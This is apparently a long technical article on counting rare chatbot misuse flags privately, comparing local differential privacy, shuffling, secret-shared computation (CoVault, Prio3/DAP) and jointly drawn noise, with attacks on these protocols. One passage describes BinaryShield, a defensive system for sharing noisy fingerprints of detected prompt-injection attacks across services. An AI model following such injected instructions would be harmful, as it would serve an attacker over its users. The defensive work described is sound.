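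No local method can avoid this problem. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that any local count of yes-or-no values must have an error of at least the order of $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$. Local noise suits common behaviour much better. If a million of the 10 million users ask for help with programming, an error of 3,000 is only 0.3% of the count. Misuse is rare, so the same error is larger than the number of fraudsters. Raising ε to 4 would reduce the error to about 440, which is small enough for the 1,800 extra flags to show. But an observer who was 50% certain about a user's flag could then become 98% certain after seeing one stored answer.

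### Mixing the records

The local model needs much of its noise because the collector knows who sent each report. In the shuffle model, each record receives a little local noise, and an intermediary called a shuffler then puts the records in random order and removes any sign of the sender. The analyst receives 10 million ones and zeros and can learn only how many ones there are. Enough randomness in the total now hides Alice's flag, so her own report no longer has to be unreliable.

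Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, calculate how much local noise this takes. If each report satisfies differential privacy at $\varepsilon_0$ on its own, the shuffled collection satisfies it at a much smaller ε, with

$$\varepsilon\le\ln\bigl(1+8\,(p-q)\,(\sqrt{r\ln(4/\delta)}+r)\bigr),\qquad r=e^{\varepsilon_0}/n.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the same expressions as before, with $\varepsilon_0$ in place of ε. The bound holds while $\varepsilon_0$ is below a limit, which is about 10.4 for 10 million users and δ = 10⁻⁸. With $\varepsilon_0$ = 10, the formula gives ε = 0.99, and randomised response flips one flag in 22,000, or about 450 in the whole population. The resulting error is about 21, compared with 3,000 in the local model, so a rise of 1,800 is again obvious.

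The proof compares two versions of the data, one where the classifier flagged Alice and one where it did not. Each other user's report acts as a "clone" of Alice's with probability $e^{-\varepsilon_0}$, and each clone is equally likely to copy her flagged or her unflagged version. Here there are about 450 clones, roughly 225 of each kind, and because their exact numbers vary by chance, Alice's own report could be any of them. The formula somewhat overstates the privacy loss. Feldman and colleagues also provide a program that computes tighter values, and *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) continues that line of work.

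Users can get even closer to central accuracy if some of them send more than one message. In *Private Counting from Anonymous Messages*, Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a protocol in which each message is worth +1 or −1. A flagged user sends a +1, and users occasionally send extra messages as noise. Some of these come in pairs of one +1 and one −1, which cancel in the total but prevent the analyst from learning anything by counting the +1s alone. The remaining extra messages produce an error that the designer can bring as close as they like to the central model's. Most users still send at most one message. The paper also proves that a protocol limited to one message per user can't match this accuracy, because its error must grow, though slowly, with the number of users.

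The drawback is that users have to trust the shuffler. In the version with an error of 21, suppose the shuffler secretly keeps the senders' names. About 12,250 records contain a yes, and 96% of those belong to users whom the classifier actually flagged, so the noise gives them almost no protection. One remedy is a mixnet, a chain of servers that each remove one layer of encryption and reorder the messages. Cheu and colleagues (2018) explain that the order stays secret as long as one server in the chain is honest. For chat logs, those servers would have to belong to organisations other than the provider, which already knows the account behind each flag.

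### Local collection at Google and Apple

Google used randomised response in its Chrome browser for a purpose close to misuse monitoring. Erlingsson and colleagues built the system, RAPPOR, in which the browsers of users who had opted in sent noisy reports about their settings. Google used the reports to study how often unwanted software had hijacked settings such as the home page or search engine.

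Repeated reports can reveal a true answer even when each report is noisy. If a person answers the same question 100 times with fresh coin flips and says yes 75 times, the chance that the true answer is no is about $10^{-24}$. RAPPOR therefore draws a noisy answer once, stores it on the device and reuses it in every later report, adding some fresh noise each time so that nobody can track the device by its stored answer. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that this works fully only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. Misuse flags do change, so if a device reused one stored answer for unflagged weeks and another for flagged weeks, without fresh noise, a sudden change in its reports could reveal the week in which its owner was flagged. Fresh noise makes the change harder to see but brings back much of the error.

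Chrome later moved at least some of this collection to another measurement system, UKM, and in 2018 a Chromium developer removed RAPPOR reporting for two web-programming features as a result (Kochi, 2018, *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*). Google's recent systems add the noise to the total. In the one Gascón and Raykova describe, a phone sends a single encrypted message and can then go offline. Servers add up the messages while they are still encrypted, and small committees of other phones hold the pieces of information needed to decrypt the sum, which already includes the noise. Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds, which limited their use.

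Apple has kept local noise for longer. Its *Learning with privacy at scale* (2017) reported a deployment to hundreds of millions of users, for data such as what people type and which websites they visit. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple learns what people ask of Genmoji, its custom emoji generator. Apple polls randomly chosen devices on whether a particular prompt fragment has appeared on them, and each device sends either the truth or a random alternative. The reply carries no IP address or account identifier, so the arrangement partly resembles the shuffle model. Apple tunes the noise so that a term stays hidden until hundreds of people use it.

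For longer texts such as emails, Apple writes synthetic messages and sends numerical representations of them to devices. Each device picks the one closest to a sample of its owner's recent emails and reports the choice with noise. Both methods cover only users who share analytics data with Apple. Apple's privacy notice *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, dated 14 September 2026, still describes opt-in collection of aggregate trends, including trends in the content its AI features process.

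Apple wants to know what is popular, so it loses little by missing terms that only a few people use. A provider looking for misuse would lose more by missing rare cases, since a new scam may matter well before hundreds of people attempt it. The provider also has to consider that some users would want its counts to be wrong.

### Fake accounts and false reports

In a central count, a fake account adds 1 if the classifier flags it and nothing if it doesn't. Local reports give each fake account more influence because the analyst has to scale up a weak signal. At ε = 1, the estimator takes the number of yes reports, subtracts 0.269 for every account, and divides the result by 0.462. A fake account that always reports yes therefore adds about 1.58 to the estimate, and one that always reports no subtracts about 0.58. At ε = 0.1, the two figures are about 10.5 and 9.5.

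Fraudsters could cancel the 1,800 extra flags from a doubling of fraud with about 3,100 accounts that always report no, because each one lowers the estimated total. In a central count, adding unflagged accounts would not lower the total. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) quotes underground prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account. At those prices, the accounts would cost between about $90 and $1,550.

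The noise of 3,000 would be larger than this shift in one week's estimate, but averaging over many weeks reduces the noise without removing a deliberate bias. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that this weakness affects every local protocol in which users send their reports in a single round. Local privacy requires each report to be almost independent of the user's data, so a small change in the reports must cause a large change in the estimate. With $m$ corrupted users, the error in a count grows from the order of $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ to the order of $(\sqrt{n}+m)/\varepsilon$. Among 10 million users, the attack's effect therefore begins to exceed the noise at a few thousand accounts, about 0.03% of the total.

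Fake users can distort the counts much more when the software asks for more detail. Suppose each user reports one of 100 categories and the software sometimes replaces it with a random one. By Cao and colleagues' formula, a fake user at ε = 1 can then add as much to a rare category as about 59 real users. Two other protocols they study limit this to about 3. In their experiments, attackers who controlled 5% of users could make ten items of their choice appear among the 15 most common.

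Cao and colleagues also tested defences. When attackers promoted ten items under one protocol, the collector could recognise almost all the fake users by patterns in their reports. Under another protocol, the attack kept much of its effect even with two defences combined. Fake users are hard to detect from a single report when that report is one flag, since 73% of honest unflagged users also send a no. However, an account that sends a no every week for a year will eventually look suspicious. Weakening the privacy guarantee by raising ε reduces the effect of the attacks that Cao and colleagues studied but may strengthen others. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) presents attacks on estimates of averages and variances that work better when ε is large.

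These attacks require control of the reports. A chatbot provider can prevent that by having its own server classify the conversation and flip the coins. A fraudster can then change only what the account types, and each fake account shifts the expected count by at most 1, as in the central model. But users have to trust the server to produce the flag, add the noise and delete the original. Avoiding that trust was the reason to accept an error of 3,000 in the local model, and the only benefit left is that the stored flags are noisy.

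### Noisy fingerprints of attack prompts

Local noise can also help services compare attacks. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) address a problem at companies such as Microsoft, where they work. A consumer chatbot and a business assistant may operate under separate privacy rules. If one detects a prompt injection, a text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions, it may not be allowed to share the prompt with the other. BinaryShield sends a noisy fingerprint of the prompt instead.

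The software first replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders. An embedding model then turns the text into a list of numbers (768 in the main privacy tests), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BinaryShield keeps only the sign of each number, as a single bit, and applies randomised response to every bit. The other services count how many bits differ between this fingerprint and those of their own logged prompts, and report only the number of close matches.

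A privacy parameter, α, controls the noise. Each bit flips with probability $1/(e^{\alpha}+1)$, which is 12% at α = 2, or about 92 of the 768 bits. At that setting, BinaryShield achieved an F1 score of 0.94 in recognising attack prompts that a language model had completely reworded. SimHash, an older fingerprinting method that mostly captures wording, scored 0.77. Gill and colleagues then hid reworded attacks in a collection of 100,000 prompts, mostly real conversations from WildChat. The correct match came first in 79.2% of searches and among the first five in 92.9%. Searching with the original embeddings, without rounding or noise, put it first in 85.3%. Accuracy fell quickly with more noise. In a collection of 50,000 prompts, the correct match came first in 44% of searches at α = 1 and in none at α = 0.1.

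An α of 2 applies to a single bit. Privacy losses add up across bits, so the guarantee for a whole 768-bit prompt is ε = 2 × 768 = 1,536. Near and Darais doubt even some deployments with an ε near 20. Two unrelated prompts differ in only about half of their bits, which lowers the figure to about 768, still far too high to guarantee meaningful privacy.

Someone who guesses what a user wrote can probably check the guess. A noiseless fingerprint of the same text would differ from the broadcast one in about 92 bits, while one of an unrelated text would differ in about 384, give or take 14. BinaryShield can hardly avoid this, since its purpose is to recognise the same attack elsewhere. Turning a fingerprint back into readable text may still be difficult, but Gill and colleagues did not test this. The method therefore seems acceptable for confirmed attacks, but riskier for innocent prompts that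 a detector has flagged by mistake.

### Central accuracy without a central holder

A provider that wants to count rare misuse needs the noise added to the total, where it barely reduces accuracy. Multi-party computation (MPC) allows this without giving one organisation every true flag. The computing parties add the noise once, before anyone sees the total, so the error at ε = 1 is again about 1.4.

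Humphries, Veitch and colleagues (2021), in *Selective MPC*, make this case for a related task in which each client holds several labelled values. Local methods lose accuracy because every client adds separate noise, all of which ends up in the total. Their protocol is more accurate than local methods by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of clients. Cheu, Smith and Ullman, who study the problem of false reports, similarly recommend MPC and shuffling to improve both accuracy and resistance to manipulation.

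The table compares the options for 10 million users at ε = 1. Its last column assumes that an attacker controls what the account reports.

| Where the noise goes | Who could expose the true flags | Typical error in the count | Effect of a fake account that always reports no |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the total, with one holder | The holder | 1.4 | None |
| On the total, computed from shares | Enough computing parties acting together | 1.4 | None |
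| Lightly on each flag, before shuffling | The shuffler | 21 | Almost none |
| On each flag | Nobody, once the noise is in | 3,000 | Lowers the count by 0.58 |

A shuffler with several messages per user could also come close to an error of 1.4, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between shuffling and MPC. But shuffled records are no longer linked to accounts. If an analyst later wants to count the users the classifier flagged for both fraud and hacking, shuffled records can provide that count only if each one included both flags from the start. With MPC, the computing parties can store shares of a user's two flags under the same code and compute the count when an analyst asks for it.

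The main objection to MPC has been its overhead. In 2018 Cheu and colleagues considered it impractical for large deployments because it needed too much communication and required participants to stay available. These requirements are a serious problem when millions of phones take part. With chat logs, the provider's server creates the shares and only a few computing parties exchange messages, so users never need to be online for the count.

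Local noise still has one advantage over MPC, because noisy flags stay noisy even if the computing parties collude to rebuild them. A cautious provider could combine the two by applying randomised response at ε = 4 before splitting the flags. Colluding parties would then find about 191,000 users marked yes, of whom only 6% were really flagged. But the error in the weekly count would rise from 1.4 to about 440, making a doubling of fraud only just visible. For misuse this rare, it would probably be better to keep the flags exact and choose computing parties with little reason to collude.

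## Splitting the records among several parties and computing on them

In secret sharing, a user's own device usually splits a value and sends the pieces to different organisations, so nobody else holds the whole value. This isn't possible with chatbot logs, because the provider has already processed the conversation in plain text and set the flag before there is anything to share. Secret sharing can therefore only protect the stored record from people who try to look at it later.

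Even this protection requires deleting the conversation and every unshared copy of the flag. A thief who finds a copy in a server log or backup can ignore the shares, and anyone who can open the conversation can run the classifier again. Suppose a provider deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps shared flags for two years so that it can compare one week with another. The shares add little protection in the first month, while the conversations still exist. For the other 23 months only the shares remain, and nobody at the provider can look up a user's flag without another party's help. A policy like the one Mireshghallah and Li describe, which keeps flagged conversations for up to two years, would remove this benefit for the users whose flags are most sensitive.

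The provider also has to send a row for every active user each week. If it sent shares only for flagged users, the computing parties could tell who was flagged by seeing whose shares arrived.

### Choosing the computing parties

The organisations that supply the data can compute on them, or they can leave that to other parties. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Synthetic Data Generation from Distributed Data* (Pereira, Pentyala and colleagues, 2022) allows for both arrangements. If a chatbot provider acted as one of two computing parties, it could recover every stored flag by persuading the other party to hand over its shares. If both parties were outsiders, the provider would have to persuade both.

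Some organisations already specialise in this work. Divvi Up, for example, is a service that computes totals from shares for others. According to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, in February 2021 its engineers began designing a protocol for this with engineers from Cloudflare Research and Mozilla. A university or an audit firm could also take part. The provider will probably pay the parties it chooses, so a reviewer should ask how much of each party's income comes from the provider.

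Separate organisations may still depend on the same supplier. The protocol those engineers began is now a draft internet standard, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*. In it, Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) warn that if all the parties keep unencrypted shares with one cloud company, that company can reconstruct every record.

The number of parties and the number of shares needed to rebuild a record also matter. Suppose that each year, each party has a 5% chance of leaking its shares and a 5% chance of losing them, and that these accidents are independent.

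| Arrangement | Chance that someone can rebuild the flags | Chance that the flags are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, both shares needed | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Three parties, any two shares needed | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Three parties, all shares needed | 0.01% | 14% |

A bank would probably choose the middle row, because it must not lose its records. For misuse monitoring, exposing old flags is much worse than losing them, since the provider has already published the weekly counts. It therefore makes sense to require every party's share, even though one failed disk could then make the store useless. Many fast protocols work differently, including the three-party and four-party protocols that Pereira and colleagues use, which tolerate only one corrupt party. In their two-party setting, each party needs to trust only itself.

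The figures in the table are optimistic because accidents are rarely independent. The parties may run the same software with the same bug, and a legal order that reaches all of them has the same effect as collusion. Deliberate collusion is also hard to detect, because two parties can copy their files to each other without running the protocol or triggering its checks. The best defence after choosing the parties well is to delete shares as soon as they are no longer needed to answer any permitted question, so that the parties have little to pool.

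Secret sharing can also fail to keep data private when an organisation both supplies data and helps compute on it. For example, if two AI providers act as the computing parties for a joint fraud count and publish the exact total, each can subtract its own count to get the other's. Stanislav Smyshlyaev raised a general version of this problem in August 2026 while steering IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026) through approval. (The IRTF is the research counterpart of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet.) If the computing parties are also the only sources of data, having one honest party is not enough to protect that party's input. Adding more providers or adding noise to the total helps.

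### CoVault's two parties in one building

*CoVault*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper by De Viti, Sheff and colleagues, presents the most complete design for querying secret-shared records. They built it for data that many individuals donate, and tested it on synthetic records of which phones came near each other during an epidemic. In a chatbot version, the provider would instead supply the data, with one row per user per week.

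CoVault puts both computing parties in the same data centre because its protocols send a very large amount of data between them. A single pair of processor cores, one on each side, can fill a connection of several gigabits per second. With 1,000 cores each, the parties would need several terabits per second, which is available only inside a data centre.

De Viti and colleagues run each party in trusted hardware from a different manufacturer to keep the parties independent. Their prototype uses Intel chips for one party and AMD chips for the other. The data centre's owner can't read either party's memory, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in Intel's design still gets only one share of each record. An attacker could target both designs at once, but De Viti and colleagues consider this unlikely to succeed.

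The parties don't learn the answer to a query either. Each receives one share of the result and passes it to the analyst, who combines the two shares. A competitor could therefore act as a computing party without learning how much fraud the provider has found.

### Authenticated shares

In the earlier clock-face example, a corrupt party could change the published total by reporting a false number. Stored records have the same weakness. Software can split a yes-or-no flag into two shares, which are random bits that differ if the flag is 1 and match if it is 0. A party that flips its own bit reverses the flag without knowing its value.

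CoVault prevents this with authenticated shares. The sender picks a random key $k$ and uses it to compute a tag $t$ from the data $m$. The tag works like a seal, since changing the data without knowing the key would almost certainly break the match. The sender then draws random strings $r_m$ and $r_k$ and sends the parties

$$(m\oplus r_m,\; k\oplus r_k,\; t)\quad\text{and}\quad(r_m,\; r_k,\; t),$$

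where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the two shares of $m$ cancels $r_m$ and leaves the data, and the key works the same way. The parties do this only inside the joint computation, where neither can see the result, and then recompute the tag. If it doesn't match $t$, one of them has altered its share. Both parties can see the tag, but neither has the whole key, so they can't use the tag to test guesses about the flag.

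Checking tags inside a joint computation is slow, so each upload carries one tag for a whole batch of records. The tag proves only that the parties used the data the provider sent. A provider could still hide a surge in fraud by sending false flags with valid tags. De Viti and colleagues assume that data sources don't do this.

### Query classes

CoVault's query interface is the query class, which consists of a list of permitted queries, a list of authorised analysts and an expiry date. Each class has its own encryption keys, and the trusted hardware receives them only after proving that it is running the program for that class. Data providers encrypt the shares for a particular class, so the shares are useless for any other purpose. The extended version of the paper, *CoVault* (2022), describes how outside experts could read the program for each class, confirm that it matches what the hardware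 is running and publish signed statements.

For misuse monitoring, a class might permit noisy weekly counts by category and country, authorise three members of the provider's safety team and an outside auditor, and expire after a year. If an analyst thinks of a new question in June, the provider has to create another class. The new class could not cover data from January, because the provider encrypted those shares for the old class and deleted the originals. This will frustrate analysts, but it stops a monitoring system from gradually becoming a general search tool.

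The expiry date needs protection from the data centre's owner, who controls the machines' clocks. Before releasing a result, CoVault has several outside services sign the time, and it withholds the result if the class has expired. The owner might also restore an old copy of the database, which would bring back deleted records or hide recent ones. De Viti and colleagues suggest known defences, such as a hardware counter that can only go up.

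In the epidemic setting, each person decides which classes may use their data, but with chat logs the provider decides, so users lose that protection. The provider could put the same week's flags into a second class with looser rules before deleting them, and users would find out only if someone was watching the public list of classes.

### Counting without revealing what matched

Suppose an analyst asks how many users were flagged for fraud in each country. An ordinary database would skip every row without a fraud flag, and anyone watching the machine could tell from the skipped rows who was flagged. A joint computation therefore has to be data-oblivious, meaning it performs the same steps whatever the records contain.

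CoVault handles such a question in chunks of 10,000 rows. It first goes through every row and attaches a hidden mark to those without a fraud flag, but removes none. It then joins pairs of chunks and sorts the rows by country, with the marked rows at the end. Next, it goes down the sorted list, keeping a running count and leaving each country's total on one row. Finally, it moves the leftover rows to the end and cuts or pads the list to a fixed length, say 100 rows for 100 countries, so that neither party can tell from the length how many countries had any fraud.

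For 10 million users, the software would merge the results from 1,000 chunks in pairs until one list remained, which takes ten rounds. Different processor cores can work on different chunks at the same time. Sorting takes the most computation, so CoVault does it only in the first round, and later rounds merge lists that are already in order.

This method handles some queries poorly. If nobody knows in advance how many groups the answer may contain, the padding has to allow for the largest possible number. Matching records between two tables, for example to find how many of this week's flagged users had a flag last month, also takes a lot of computation. De Viti and colleagues recommend doing such matching once, when the data arrive. Public details can greatly reduce the computation a query needs, because the parties can use them to select rows before the joint computation begins. For example,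 the week of a record isn't secret, so a weekly count needs to process only that week's rows.

### The price of full malicious security

CoVault's protocols use garbled circuits. One party, the generator, encrypts the computation by replacing every 0 and 1 with random labels. The other party, the evaluator, runs the encrypted computation without knowing what the labels mean. The semi-honest version is fairly fast, but it doesn't stop a dishonest generator from encrypting a different computation from the one both parties agreed on.

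DualEx, the protocol that De Viti and colleagues use for most of their tests, runs the computation twice, with the parties' roles reversed the second time, and compares the results. If they differ, the system stops so that people can inspect it. This roughly doubles the work and catches most cheating, but a corrupt party can still learn one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The party does this by encrypting a computation that gives the right result only if some fact about the data is true. If the results match, the party learns that the fact is true, and the cheating goes undetected.

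A leaked bit about billions of encounters may not matter much in an epidemic study, but in misuse monitoring one bit can be someone's whole record. A corrupt party that suspects Alice and knows which row is hers could make the result correct only if she has a fraud flag. If she has one, the party confirms its suspicion without being noticed, and it risks discovery only if she doesn't. The noise on the published count doesn't protect her, because the party learns the bit from the comparison. De Viti and colleagues point to techniques that limit which facts can leak and how often. Their hardware also makes the attack harder, since the attacker would first have to break one manufacturer's protections.

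AG2PC, a protocol with full malicious security, has no such leak. A corrupt party can still refuse to finish, so a company that wanted to hide a surge in fraud could block a figure, which outsiders would notice, but could not falsify it. AG2PC is also much slower. When De Viti and colleagues sorted 10,000 numbers with one core per party, DualEx took twice as long as the semi-honest protocol, and AG2PC took about 11 times as long as DualEx. With two cores per party, DualEx could do both of its runs at once and was 8% slower than the semi-honest protocol on one core.

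Two weeks of encounters in a country of 80 million people would produce an estimated 165.9 billion records. Running one query over them within 24 hours would take an estimated 537 core pairs with semi-honest security, 1,074 with DualEx and about 13,000 with AG2PC.

Nobody has run the query at that scale. The largest real test used 22 core pairs on 28 million records, because Google limited access to the Intel hardware and thousands of cores would have exceeded the researchers' budget. Within that range, doubling the cores nearly halved the time. The larger figures come from a model that adds up the measured time of each step and assumes every machine waits for the slowest one at each stage. The model matched the real tests well, but the DualEx estimate goes about 50 times beyond the largest of them, and the AG2PC estimate about 600 times. Failed machines and crowded networks could make a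 real deployment slower. The tests' use of synthetic data is less of a concern, because a data-oblivious computation takes the same time whatever the records contain.

### A rough estimate for 10 million users

A chatbot with 10 million weekly users produces far fewer records than epidemic tracking does. CoVault splits the work into chunks of a fixed size, so the amount of computation should be roughly proportional to the number of rows. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates based on this scaling, not measurements. They assume that a query over users' rows takes as much computation per record as the epidemic query, which counts the different people someone met. A simple fraud count should take less.

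| Protocol | What one corrupt party can do | Core pairs for 165.9 billion records in 24 hours (De Viti and colleagues' estimate) | Time for 10 million rows on one core pair | Data sent for 10 million rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | Break the security completely | 537 | 47 minutes | 1 terabyte, mostly one way |
| DualEx | Learn one bit or stop the computation | 1,074 | 1.6 hours | 1 terabyte each way |
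| AG2PC | Stop the computation | 13,000 | 19 hours | 17 terabytes each way |

Taking in the records requires additional computing time. *CoVault*'s extended version reports tests with DualEx in which one core pair processed 584,000 records per hour and eight core pairs processed 4.75 million. At the measured rate, one core pair would take about 17 hours to process 10 million rows. The paper's estimates for whole cities and countries allow about twice as many cores as that rate implies, which would raise the time to about 34 hours. A provider might need less time because it could upload large batches that need no matching, whereas the test system had to check a tag for every 20 records and match reports from two phones.

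Accepting the one-bit leak reduces the core pairs needed for a whole country's encounters from 13,000 to 1,074, which could decide whether the project happens at all. For a weekly misuse query, it shortens the run on a single pair of cores from a day to two hours. Even with full malicious security, that query would cost about $4 in computing time if a core cost 10 cents an hour, so there is little reason to accept the leak at this scale.

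The parties might not need to share a building either. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 17 terabytes in under four hours, so two organisations in different cities could run AG2PC overnight with a few cores each. They would then be physically as well as legally separate, and trusted hardware would be an extra safeguard instead of the main thing keeping them apart. De Viti and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and a provider that wanted dozens of queries a week would soon need the faster network.

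Newer systems may reduce the overhead further. *ORQ* (2025) describes a system that supports both semi-honest and malicious security and avoids much of the usual overhead of matching tables. It ran all of TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, on test data whose largest table has about 60 million rows. De Viti and colleagues wrote that they knew of no system with malicious security that could handle even millions of records, but that may now be out of date.

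Another idea is to relax the cryptography, since the final answer is noisy anyway. In *Geometric Garbling*, Tajima, O'Neill and colleagues protect the values inside the computation with random noise instead of encrypted labels. In one test, this cut the time from ten minutes to three and the network traffic from 488 to 32 megabytes, with almost the same accuracy as a computation without cryptography. But every noisy value inside the computation uses some of the privacy budget, and the method so far protects only against semi-honest parties. It also assumes that one organisation holds all the data in plain text, so it doesn't suit a store of secret-shared flags.

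### Adding up validated shares

A provider that wants only weekly counts can avoid garbled circuits. Each party can add up its shares and release one total. But the parties can't see what they are adding. A faulty or dishonest sender could share the number 5,000 in place of a flag, and its shares would look as random as any others.

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, solves this by attaching a proof to each record. A number $x$ is a valid flag only if $x(x-1)=0$, which is true for 0 and 1 but not for 5,000. The sender, who knows $x$, does the multiplication and shares some extra values that describe it. The parties use these values to test the equation at a random point and exchange short messages about the result. They learn whether the record is valid and nothing else about it, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. Barnes, Cook and colleagues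 (2026) specify the current version, Prio3, in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*.

The Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) defines how to run such a computation over the internet with exactly two computing parties, a leader and a helper. The sender encrypts one share for each and uploads both to the leader, which forwards the helper's share but cannot read it. The two parties check the proof together. If the proof fails, they reject the record. Otherwise, each adds its share to a running total. Once a batch reaches a minimum size, an analyst can request the two totals and combine them. DAP counts each record only once and releases only one result per batch, because the difference between two results could reveal the records that arrived in between.

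Most uses of Prio involve millions of phones, any of which might send invalid data. Here the only sender is the provider's server, which could produce false but valid flags as easily as true ones, and Geoghegan and colleagues make clear that a proof of validity doesn't show that the data is true. Checking validity is still useful, because noise designed for a sensitivity of 1 would hardly protect a user whose row added 300 to the count through a software error. With Prio3, an outside party can confirm that no row adds more than 1, but not that the provider sent only one row per user. Each report carries a random number that prevents anyone from submitting it twice, but the provider could create two separate reports for the same account.

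Without noise, a batch that meets the minimum size can still reveal one person's data. An insider who obtained Alice's encrypted report before the parties processed it could upload it with 99,999 invented reports that all contain 0. The batch would satisfy a minimum of 100,000, and its exact total would equal Alice's flag. DAP leaves noise optional, but a provider should require both parties to add it before releasing their totals.

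Prio3 has variants for single counts, sums, lists of sums, histograms and rows of several yes-or-no values. Means, standard deviations and linear regressions are also possible. The yes-or-no variant fits the weekly row for fraud, hacking and influence operations. But the provider has to choose the statistic before it creates the shares. To count users with both fraud and hacking flags, it would have to include that combination from the start. A histogram with one entry for every combination would need eight entries for three categories and 1,024 for ten. Breaking the results down by 100 countries would multiply either number by 100, and the work grows in proportion to the number of entries.

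This inflexibility has a large privacy benefit. Once the parties have added a week's rows to their totals, they can delete every individual share, though they have to remember which reports they have already counted. If they begin to collude a year later, they can recover only old weekly totals, whereas in CoVault they could rebuild every stored flag for as long as the shares exist.

In DAP, one honest party is enough to keep the flags private, but both must be honest to guarantee a correct total, because either can change it by any amount. This hardly matters if the counts are for the provider's own use. If the provider publishes them as evidence of safety, two outside organisations should run the protocol, although even they would have to trust the flags the provider sends.

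Summing validated shares is therefore the better starting point for the weekly fraud count. A provider should keep rows in a store like CoVault's only if analysts have specific questions that require them, such as how the flagged users in one category break down by country and language. It should also set those rows to expire soon.

Neither specification is a finished standard yet. The IETF working group began its final call for comments on DAP in September 2025, according to the history of an earlier draft, Pitman, Patton and colleagues' *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (2026). In December the chairs asked for revisions and noted that DAP depended heavily on the document that defines Prio3. On the working group's mailing list in 2026, the editors said they hoped to restart or continue the final call after another draft. Draft 20 followed on 21 October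 2026. The Prio3 document is further along. It passed its final call in July 2026, and the IRTF's steering group began voting on it on 18 October, with no objections from the first three members to respond. Open-source versions of Prio3 are available, including one from Cloudflare, so a provider could start building now and update its software if the drafts change.

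## Adding noise that no party can know or remove

The computing parties can add up their shares to get the exact number of flagged users, but someone has to add noise before that number is released. Suppose the true count is 11,798 and party A draws noise of +1, so the analyst sees 11,799. Party A can subtract 1 to get the exact count. With a second exact count, it could work out one user's flag, as in the Iceland example.

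A party that controls the noise can do more damage. It can remove the protection for everyone by always choosing 0, or make fraud appear to have doubled by choosing 1,800. Fu and Wang (2024) describe both attacks in *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy*. The other parties can't detect either attack because they see only shares of the noise and then a total that already includes it.

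To prevent any party from removing all the noise, each party can add an amount that would be enough by itself to protect the data. Alternatively, the parties can jointly generate a single noise value inside the computation, so that none of them learns it.

### Separate noise from each party

Each party can add its own noise with very little work and no extra messages. In the earlier clock-face example, three parties held totals of 2, 11 and 89, which add up to 102 and wrap around to 2. If they privately draw noise of +1, −2 and 0 and add it to their totals, they release 3, 9 and 89, which add up to 101 and wrap around to 1. *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree* (2026) uses the same method, which works because each party's total already looks like a random number before the noise is added.

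If each of the three parties draws Laplace noise at ε = 1, any two can pool their draws and subtract them, but the third party's noise still gives the full guarantee. The extra noise makes answers less accurate. Each draw has a variance of 2, so the sum of three has a variance of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.4, compared with 2 for two parties and 1.4 for a single draw. To bring the standard deviation back to 1.4 with three parties, the provider would have to raise ε to about 1.7, which uses up the privacy budget 1.7 times as fast.

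An error of 2.4 hardly matters for the weekly fraud count, where the classifier's false flags already vary by about 100. It matters more for a small country with five flagged users. The error would also grow with the number of parties. If all 10 million users added their own noise, as in the local model, it would be about 4,500.

The parties could reduce the error by each contributing only part of the noise. This is simplest with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, because the sum of Gaussian values is also Gaussian. Gaussian noise does require a δ above zero. Three parties could each contribute a third of the required variance, but if two of them collude, only that third remains to protect the data. Fu and Wang show that if a share α of the parties may collude, the total variance must rise by a factor of 1/(1 − α). For one colluder in three, the factor is 1.5, which raises the error by 22%. For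 two in three, it is 3, so each party must again add the full amount of noise.

A party that breaks the rules by adding no noise does no harm if every other party adds enough, but one that adds a huge amount can ruin the count. This creates no new weakness in the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, because either party can already change the total by any amount. It would weaken a store like CoVault's, where authenticated shares stop a party from altering the stored data, but a party free to choose its noise could still alter the answer.

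Fu and Wang tried to close this gap with a statistical test, run inside the joint computation, of whether a batch of noise values follows the right distribution. The test wrongly rejects about one honest batch in 20, and it needs many noise values, whereas a weekly count has only one. A simpler safeguard would be for the joint computation to cut off each party's noise at ±20. At ε = 1, an honest draw exceeds that limit about twice in a billion, and a cheating party could shift the count by at most 20. That is probably good enough for a count in the thousands.

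### Drawing one value together

When a count covers only a handful of users, or the privacy budget is tight, it is worth drawing a single noise value that no party knows. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues showed how to do this in *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006), published the year differential privacy appeared. Participants secret-share their data, check that the shared values are valid, generate shares of noise, and add these to their shares of the total. They reconstruct only the noisy sum.

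The noise is made from random bits that no party knows. Each party chooses a bit and secret-shares it, and the parties combine the bits inside the computation with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If party A always submits 1 and party B tosses a fair coin, the result is still a fair coin toss. One honest party is therefore enough, provided that the others can't make their bits depend on that party's bit. If A could copy B's bit without reading it, the XOR would always be 0. Dwork and colleagues use a form of secret sharing that prevents such copying.

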